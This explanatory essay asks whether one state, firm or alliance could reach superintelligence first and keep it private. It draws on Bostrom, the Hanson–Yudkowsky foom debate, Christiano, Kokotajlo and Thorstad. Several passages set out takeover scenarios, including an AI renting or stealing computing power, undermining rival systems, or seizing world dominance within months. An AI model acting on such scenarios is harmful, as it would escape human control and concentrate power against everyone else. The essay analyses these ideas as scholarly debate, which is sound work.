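# Could one state or firm reach superintelligence first and keep it private?

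## What would an exclusive singularity be?

An exclusive singularity is a scenario in which one state, firm or bloc of states builds superintelligent AI well before anyone else and keeps the systems and the methods behind them to itself. The futurist Zoltan Istvan, in *What if one country achieves the singularity first* (2015), used the phrase for a nation that owns the first superintelligent AI and lets only its own citizens, or only its wealthy or its party officials, connect to it. Istvan expected connecting to mean uploading one's mind into a machine, but the scenario does not require uploading, only that whoever holds the technology shuts others out.

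Most of the vocabulary is older than Istvan's column, and writers use it so loosely that two people can mean different things by the same words.

### The terms and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do. A single system could, for example, draft a contract and debug a payroll program, each as well as a competent person. Researchers set the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten equally weighted abilities with tests adapted from human psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also starts from a taxonomy of human cognition that an AGI should match. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, focuses more on effects, and concerns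 AGI capable enough to profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed.

Who counts as first depends partly on the definition. Under the psychological approach, a system must match humans across the whole range of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the systems researchers tested in 2025 did not meet this standard because they were weak in long-term memory storage, though strong in knowledge. A project with an equally uneven system could still be far ahead of its rivals in AI research, and that lead might matter more than the overall score.

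Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields, so a chess program doesn't qualify, however strong it is.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Six redesigns then take just under 24 months,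 and the total never reaches 24 however many more follow. If every redesign instead takes twelve months, six take six years, and progress is steady rather than explosive. Good's argument gives a reason to expect AI to keep improving AI once an ultraintelligent machine exists, but no reason to expect the redesign time to halve, and much of the later dispute is about that.

Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its length is described as "fast" or "slow", though some writers prefer "hard" or "soft". *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) illustrates a hard takeoff with a story about Tóngzhì, an android that helps its human makers redesign it repeatedly until it is on the verge of superintelligence. Tóngzhì's takeoff is also local, meaning it happens mostly inside one project rather than across the whole economy.

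The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the term "singularity." His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) uses it to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. His definition doesn't require one party to control the singularity. One of the routes he described was a large computer network "waking up" together with its users, and such a network would not need a single owner. He did foresee a race, however, because he thought the competitive advantage of automation was so compelling that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

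*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. It does not have to involve AI, as Bostrom allows that a universal, self-enforcing moral code might also qualify.

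His book *Superintelligence* (2014) then discussed a decisive strategic advantage, the position from which one project might create a singleton. Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), summarises this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage is relative to what everyone else has. Pablo writes in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

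One of Grace's readers, Joshua Fox, offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a smaller-scale example, since a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others objected that the Spanish victories owed much to European diseases and local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote on AI takeoff, replied that an AI taking over the world would probably have local allies too. I don't think this exchange settles whether the Spanish technology was decisive, and people would face the same doubt if they had to judge an AI lead in advance.

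### Five conditions

An earlier column by Istvan, Motherboard's *A global arms race to create a superintelligent AI is looming* (2015), puts the case for exclusivity in its shortest form. Whoever launches a superintelligent AI first will probably have the strongest one indefinitely, because its owner can program it to undermine and control all the others. That sentence runs together five conditions:

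1. The actor arrives first.
2. Its lead is large relative to the pace of progress.
3. It withholds the systems and the methods.
4. It turns the capability into output or power.
5. It withstands what rivals and its own government do.

Each of them can hold while the next one fails.

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability (treated, for simplicity, as a single number) doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. An actor can therefore be months ahead and have only a small advantage in capability, which is why Bostrom ties the size of the gap to the length of the takeoff.

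An actor with a large lead may also decide to sell access to its technology. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology to society at large, because it is more useful when used at a larger scale. A firm can sell answers from an AI system without revealing its method, just as people can use a search engine without seeing its code. Its customers then share in the capability, so the singularity is not fully exclusive. A firm might also sell a weaker system and keep its best one for internal deployment, meaning use within the firm.

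Secrecy does not bring power. A ministry with a superintelligent system but only enough hardware to run a few copies would gain some brilliant advisers, but its factories and army would not immediately change. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make the team equivalent to ten trillion dollars of ordinary effort, which he considered still only a modest fraction of world output. Another reader, diegocaleiro, objected that the team need not outproduce the world if it can beat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that states were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let the firm plunder them, though he granted that a sophisticated AI might do well against an unprepared world.

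The example of a billion-dollar team is now out of date. By 2025 Bostrom was writing of capital requirements in the hundreds of billions of dollars for frontier developers, the companies whose AI systems are among the most capable of their time. A developer with a budget of 100 billion dollars needs a hundredfold gain to reach the same ten trillion, which is a much smaller gain than the billion-dollar team needed but still a very large one. There may also be a slower way to get there. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot catch up.

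Finally, the leader's power has to survive how others react to it. The United States built the atomic bomb first, kept the methods secret and had a weapon of obvious military value. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how a plan for international control collapsed once Stalin recognised that the Western powers could outvote the Soviet bloc, and the Cold War followed instead of a singleton. A firm could meet the first four conditions and still lose everything to a law that its own country passes.

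The third and fourth conditions are also in tension. A firm that withholds its best system earns nothing from outside customers for it, so it has to fund the next one some other way. A state can pay out of taxes, which is one reason the holder's identity matters.

### Four possible holders

A private firm chooses which products to develop, whom to sell them to and at what price. If it kept a superintelligent system to itself, it would shut out nearly everyone, including its own government. It would have to do this while under that government's authority, with its staff and much of its hardware on that government's territory.

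A firm under state direction is a different case, and American defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin are the familiar model. Private shareholders own them, but the government is their main buyer, issues the security clearances, places its own employees in their plants and can compel them to put its orders first. State direction could also create part of an AI company's lead. Bostrom describes how a government could license one company, waive antitrust rules so that it can absorb its competitors, and restrict those competitors' access to advanced chips.

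In a state project, officials own and run the work, as they did in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. That project's history shows why "the state" should not be treated as one actor. Bostrom recounts that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Bostrom also calculates that an American state project, even under full democratic control, would leave 95.8% of the world's population without ownership or influence. In June 2025 he knew of no national government operating a frontier AI project, at least publicly.

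An alliance would pool the work of several states. The usual models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is the better model because the main uses of AGI are likely to be commercial. Intelsat's members held shares, and their votes depended largely on what they invested and how much they used the system. Such an alliance could share everything among its members and still shut out everyone else. Secrecy would be harder, and Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent theft. Even an alliance with many members could face rivals, as Intelsat did when the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up their own system, Intersputnik.

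Grace notes that, within any of the four, Bostrom's book also distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it. Thousands of engineers may build a system, while a few executives or ministers decide how to use it.

### The shared alternative

In a shared takeoff, many firms and countries reach superintelligence together. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world under one dominant AI with a fairly stable population of AIs that compete and cooperate well into the singularity. A shared takeoff could be fast. Grace points out that the copies of a single AI program might together far outperform humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control the copies. In the scheme of *Paths to singleton*, a world of several powers could persist or later become a singleton.

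Whether a takeoff stays in one place depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of technology to followers through publication, trade, imitation, hiring or theft. The most portable thing to steal in AI is a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Another of Grace's readers, Larks, compared this with nuclear cooperation. A country that defects from nuclear cooperation must still build reactors and acquire fissile material, while one that defects from a joint AI project might need only some thumb drives.

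Larks also asked why a government that could see a leading project's code would not simply run it. Daniel Filan suggested two reasons for delay: the follower may take a while to accept that its own approach will not win, and the code may be specific to the leader's hardware. The second reason concerns compute, the hardware and processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Hardware cannot be copied the way code can. Governments can restrict the export of chips and of the machines that make them, and a host country can seize a data centre on its soil. Someone who steals a large model's weights can do little with them without compute. A rival that has compute but lacks the weights has to train its own model. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, would spare that rival the training, but it would still have to pay for the hardware.

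## Could one project improve faster than the rest of the world combined?

A follower can keep up with a leader if the leader's improvements reach it, or if it finds its own about as quickly. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether followers could still keep up once AI was improving AI. They debated it again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later papers. "Foom" is their word for a takeoff that is very fast and local.

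Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI could go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In "Setting the Stage", Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Neither man was defending slow progress. Hanson expected the next great change in economic growth to take a few years at most and leave a world economy that doubles in a week to a month, so Paul Christiano's later case for a slow takeoff is part of a different dispute.

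### A company that keeps its tools to itself

In "Fund UberTool?" Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist. A company called UberTool has chosen a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions of dollars improving them in repeated rounds. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The plan is a business version of an exclusive singularity. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that it had even a tiny chance of working.

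The nearest real case Hanson could think of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco hypertext, video conferencing, and the first mouse seen in public. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on the right loop, using computer tools to build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. In "Friendly Teams" Hanson doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

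Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI. He thinks Engelbart failed because too little of what his team produced made the team itself more capable. A better text editor helps a programmer work, but it doesn't improve the programmer's brain, which does most of the inventing.

### Why the gains might stay inside

Yudkowsky builds his case on that difference. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" he distinguishes whatever does the improving from the things it improves. Evolution produced cats and butterflies but rarely changed how evolution itself works, with sexual reproduction one of the few exceptions. Scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers, yet progress has sped up because discoveries lead to further discoveries. An AI that could redesign itself would also change the part that does the discovering.

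Such an AI might still fail to improve much. Yudkowsky writes that asking a weak one to rewrite itself would be like asking a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. Above some threshold, though, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement. He calls this average k, a symbol borrowed from the physics of nuclear chain reactions. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81 more, and the whole chain adds up to ten improvements. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred, and the chain doesn't end. Two projects on either side of the threshold could therefore look much alike until one began to improve far faster than the other.

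"Hard Takeoff" describes events that could tip an AI into rapid self-improvement. The AI might rent or steal a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky argues that even if ten thousand times more computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, that would be a large gain, and every later improvement would run on the bigger machine. The AI might also learn to do AI theory as well as its makers. He expects most of the progress there to come from a few deep insights into architecture, the basic design of a mind. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that appeared some fifteen years after the debate began, he said in the live debate that about ten such insights were still missing, or perhaps only one or two important ones.

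This makes a takeoff local only if the gains stay with the project that made them. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky points out that the AI programs of his day had little in common. Two programs that each learned about apples would store that knowledge in different forms, so neither could simply copy the other's. Moving a code improvement between programs of different designs would be just as hard. An AI that could understand a rival's improvement and adapt it could already do AI research, and he thinks a takeoff should have started somewhere by then.

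In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky responds to the economic objection that if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the leading nation should pull further ahead every year, which it doesn't. His explanation is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Where little information crossed, as between Europe and the Americas before Columbus, one side fell far behind. By the same argument, an AI could pull far ahead, since its improvements to itself might never spread to other projects.

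The analogy holds only while the AI's improvements stay inside the project. Engineers who understand an improvement can take it to another employer. But if the AI finds the improvements itself, fewer people need to understand them, so fewer should leak this way as the AI takes over more of the research. This supports Yudkowsky's position, for a firm as much as for a state.

In "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky says that a takeoff lasting two years, rather than a week, would still be enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. If the takeoff takes that long, his argument depends on secrecy as well as speed.

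### Why innovations usually spread

Hanson draws his evidence from the history of growth, in which he counts four earlier jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In "Friendliness Factors" he looks at how unevenly the gains from such innovations were shared. The form of life that won on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry led to much less inequality between competitors, which he attributes mainly to information leaking far more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards.

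That is a short series to forecast from, and Hanson himself gave a 25% to 50% chance that the pattern of growth jumps would not continue. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who groups brains, farming and self-improving AI in one series has already assumed that they are alike in the respect that matters.

The two men agreed more closely about which conditions would let the best competitor win by a wide margin. Hanson's essay lists several, including unequal resources, advantages that build on earlier wins, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and antitrust rules narrow the margin. Rivals that own large shares in one another may mind less if another wins, and may also share more information, as allies might. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added, among other things, how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement.

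By the time he wrote "Wrapping Up", Hanson had traced most of the disagreement to architecture and content. Architecture means a system's most important and least modular features, and content means the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content and most developers build to common designs, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

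Hanson then supposes instead that a system finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its power and makes it just capable enough to find the next. Together they multiply its power by about a million. He thinks this is nowhere near enough, because a single mind would need 34 doublings to match a world of roughly ten billion people. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. By the same crude count, a project that already runs a million copies of an AI as able as a person needs only 14 doublings.

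Hanson also expected the incompatible designs of 2008 to disappear. In "Shared AI Wins", he writes that new technologies start out in many forms, including steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle into one that later seems obvious. People who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can use one another's work.

Suppose one project makes 10 improvements a month, and everyone else together makes 90 and shares them. If the project neither shares its improvements nor uses theirs, it has 10 to their 90. If it uses what the others publish and publishes nothing, it has 100 to their 90, a useful lead but not a runaway one. If its AI then raises the project's own output to 1,000 a month, it has 1,090 to their 90. Hanson's history of innovation is a good guide to the first two cases. Yudkowsky claims that AI makes the third possible, and no earlier technology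 could have tested that claim.

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of emulated human brains. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he criticizes a scenario that he thinks resembles the plot of a super-villain comic. In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful set of innovations in AI design and keeps it secret. The team's AI becomes better at stealing or innovating than everyone else put together, and takes over the world within days to months.

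Hanson gives fifteen reasons against it. He argues that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture had mattered only modestly to system performance, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He also says that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Humans, he adds, seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may not have required a very different brain. A reader, Romeo Stevens, complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than his confident wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. The list summarizes Hanson's view well but doesn't prove it.

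In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson put the point in terms of how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes from a few big advances. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. The best locomotives since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He admitted that AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, but he thought it was in line with those of the previous seventy years. Hanson has never given the local scenario, in which one project outpaces the rest of the world, a probability of zero. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, an estimate that progress since then has made hard to defend.

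### How developers have built AI since 2008

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches the book for predictions that later events could test, and scores them.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a vast hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
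| Can AI systems easily exchange what they learn? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What drives progress? | Algorithms, far more than computing power | Hardware gets more of the credit | Hanson |
| How much does existing human knowledge matter? | Little, with the right architecture | A great deal | Unclear |
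| How many insights does AI need? | A handful | Many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

Overall, Hanson did a little better, though a reader who weighed the topics differently could see anything from a draw to a clear win for him.

The amount of computing power needed matters most for who could win. Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the deep-learning boom dates from 2012, when AlexNet's creators used graphics chips to train a far larger image-recognition network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power that developers used for machine-learning runs doubled every six months. The small team in a basement, which came up so often in the live debate, now looks unlikely to win, though a large firm, a state or an alliance still could.

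High costs alone don't guarantee a shared takeoff. Hanson himself lists unequal resources and advantages that build on earlier wins among the things that widen the winner's margin. Few others can afford to follow a frontier developer, even if they know how its system works. So events have borne out Hanson's account of how AI would progress, but they give less support to his conclusion that no project would get far ahead.

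But success also attracts money to the rest of the field. J. Storrs Hall, who has written a book on AI, made this point in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. Almost nobody invested in aviation before 1910. Once people saw that aeroplanes worked, money and talent poured in, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Hall expected the same of AI, with results attracting investment and investment producing more results. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs through the whole industry, so it helps the leader's competitors too.

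Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading systems now use the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Yudkowsky had expected incompatible designs to keep one project's gains from helping another, but that barrier has largely gone. The remaining barrier is secrecy. Google chose to publish the transformer, but a project that wanted an exclusive singularity would keep such an advance to itself.

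One commenter on the retrospective objected to the score on whether AI systems would exchange what they have learned, because two language models still can't pass knowledge directly to each other. Developers can train one model on another's outputs, but they mostly train each new model from scratch. The objection seems fair. Yudkowsky was wrong about methods that people carry between projects, but much closer to right about content that AI systems might exchange.

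Yudkowsky also did better on generality. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike skill at biology research that couldn't learn many other jobs, just as no economy makes only toasters. Another commenter thinks very general architectures obviously favour Yudkowsky's side, while massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world obviously favour Hanson's. Generality makes an internal loop easier to imagine, because the same system can write code, design experiments and read the results. Yudkowsky has since claimed that he predicted simple designs that generalise widely, but according to the retrospective, the book doesn't clearly state this prediction.

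The evidence is mixed on how much AI systems need human knowledge to improve. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson thought it very slight evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, needed human games to get started. General language models learn from a large part of everything people have written, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section. Much of the writing these models learn from is open to every developer, which has helped followers keep up.

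The scoring is careful but has limits. It covers one book of about 700 pages, parts of which the scorer only skimmed, and it includes only claims on which there was already strong evidence. Several of the questions overlap, so Hanson's three points on sharing and hardware are not independent successes. Most importantly, people did nearly all the AI research in the years it covers. Yudkowsky's main prediction is about what happens when AI does that research, so the scoring can't confirm or refute it.

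### Would the gains keep coming?

Even if an AI begins to improve itself, the process may not go on for long. But the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, he says, a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

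Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this evidence comes from one moment in the history of computing and can't show that the proportion will still hold after many rounds of self-improvement. He calls such evidence "local", meaning local in time, not confined to one project. That moment was also unusually favourable, because nearly all the easy discoveries had yet to be made. And a talent for design set Turing apart. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but still unable to do what he did.

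In Yudkowsky's terms, k might be above 1 today and fall below 1 once the easy improvements run out. Thorstad gives examples of research in which good ideas became harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling transistor counts at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014 only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital, while their research productivity fell eighteenfold. A single bottleneck can also slow improvement. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the program becomes at most ten times faster.

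Yudkowsky had replied to this kind of worry in 2008. He argued that evolution exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that each step towards human intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. He also argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them could speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Hanson's argument is stronger, because although there may be a lot of room for improvement above the human level, we can't infer from that how quickly anyone will find the improvements.

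Thorstad's objection is compatible with a shorter burst of growth. He argues against growth by several orders of magnitude, and he grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A project could become a hundred times better at AI research and then stall. Its rivals would then have some time to catch up, and the discoveries they needed would be easier to make because the leader would already have shown that they were possible. Whether they had enough time would depend on what the leader did with its advantage in the meantime.

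Some of the bottlenecks lie outside the project. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories, capital equipment and a lot of energy, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. An AI could rewrite its own code in private, but a firm would have to buy more chips for it from suppliers who may also sell to competitors. A state could requisition what lies within its borders, and an alliance could draw on the mines and factories of several countries.

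## Does one winner require a fast takeoff?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether the leading project becomes the only winner depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the first project finishes before the second one starts. If it lasts many times longer, several projects go through it at the same time. A fast takeoff is therefore the easiest way to get a single winner, but it may not be the only way, because a lead can grow or shrink while all the projects are speeding up.

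### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom measures a takeoff from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with access to modern information and tools. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build to find out how long leads usually last. The country that came second needed roughly 49 months to catch up on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on launching a satellite, 1 on putting a person into space, 4 on the intercontinental missile and 60 on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. All six leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He concludes that two projects would almost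 never be in a fast takeoff at the same time, would very probably overlap in a slow one, and might or might not overlap in a moderate one.

The six races were all between two superpowers and all needed heavy industry, so they are weak evidence about a race between companies. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a closer match, since they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, but academics did not publish them until 1976 and 1978. So a state can keep a lead of a few years even in pure ideas, at least when few people know there is anything to look for.

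A project's lead may shrink or grow during a takeoff. Imitation is usually easier than invention, and Bostrom compares followers to cyclists sheltered from a headwind by the rider in front. A government may also tax, seize or break up a firm that gets too far ahead, though this is less of a worry for a state project. But a follower that falls too far behind may lose the advantage of imitating, because it no longer understands the leader's work or lacks the technology that the work builds on. The leader might also sabotage its rivals or stop its own leaks. And an AI that does its own research has no disgruntled employees whom a competitor could hire or bribe.

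### A takeoff that speeds up

Bostrom puts the pace of a takeoff in a rough equation:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project's staff, the outside world and, increasingly, the AI itself. At the "crossover", the AI begins to contribute more than the other two combined.

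Bostrom thinks one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a fast takeoff, even if a rival's takeoff overlaps with its own. Suppose each takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to get from there to strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes while its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

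He also gives a simple model in which capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. From there, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If a follower runs the same course four months later, the leader is about 1.17 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches the crossover. The ratio is about 2.2 fourteen months after the crossover and about 5.4 after seventeen months, although the lead is still four months.

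The model's capability becomes infinite at 18 months, so its predictions for the last few weeks before then can't be taken literally. It also assumes that the system gets easier to improve as it gets better, whereas Thorstad expects the opposite. The gap also can't open until late. In a comment on the same chapter, Katja Grace points out that before the crossover most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the system.

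### What four months are worth

The earlier example of a six-month lead follows a general rule. If capability doubles every d months, a project with a lead of L months is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its follower. With a four-month lead, the ratio is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, if capability doubles every twelve months, and 2^4, or 16, if it doubles every month. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough to dominate the world, but a sixteenfold advantage would go beyond the ordinary market leadership of a firm that is 26% better than its nearest competitor.

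That calculation keeps the lead fixed while progress speeds up twelvefold, which is a large assumption.

| What happens to the four-month lead | Lead when capability doubles monthly | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 4 months | 16 times |
| It shrinks to a quarter | 1 month | 2 times |
| It shrinks as much as the doubling time does | about 10 days | 1.26 times |

In the bottom row the speed-up gains the leader nothing. Most of the argument about slow takeoffs is really about which row applies.

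### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

In 2014, Paul Christiano doubted that a small team could outgrow the world, but he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most people. Without such changes, he said in Grace's reading group, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He later argued that the changes probably won't be that sudden.

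In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposes calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore still be an upheaval lasting only a few years. That puts it in Bostrom's moderate range, so the two disagree less than their terms suggest. Bostrom said a moderate takeoff could produce either one winner or several.

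Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. That weaker system would already transform the economy and give its owner military capabilities almost as great as the stronger one would. The strongest system would then arrive in a world full of systems nearly as strong. Many developers will have spent years trying to make AI as useful as they can, so few large improvements should be left for any one of them to find.

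The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans went to the Moon, so a small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, which left an easy gain available, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities all the time. Others reply that an algorithm can sometimes make a hopelessly slow calculation quick, and that the last missing piece of AGI might be such an algorithm. Christiano said he knew of no such jump that had mattered much to the economy, and that even one example would make him more sympathetic to the fast view. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

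Christiano's argument gives good reasons to expect smooth progress, but weaker reasons to expect several competitors. The firm that builds AGI could also have built the slightly worse version before it, and the best AI in the world could improve smoothly even if one project led the whole way. For gradual progress to produce many competitors, the weaker systems, or the profits from them, must also spread. Christiano expects that they will, because a firm that lets others use its technology can spend what they pay on developing more.

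### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a slow takeoff, which he called "soft", but disputed the conclusion that people drew from it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) supposes that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project or one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

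He notes that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because a single iron-hulled steamship could defeat a whole fleet of the older kind. Later ships made those obsolete in turn, and newer fighter planes did the same to older ones. He compares countries across time using Elo ratings, the scores that rank chess players. A 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If everything moves 10 times faster, those 30 years become three, and if it moves 100 times faster, they become about four months.

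No country ever got 30 years ahead, so a project would need some way to do better. Kokotajlo offers a small model in which each project finds innovations and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use its own hoard and everything that is public. If there are 1,000 public innovations, and the leader has hoarded 50 and its nearest rival 20, the leader can use 1,050 and the rival 1,020. Because the leader can use what everyone else publishes, it doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate had assumed it must. And if having more innovations makes a project more productive, the leader's hoard grows faster than its rival's.

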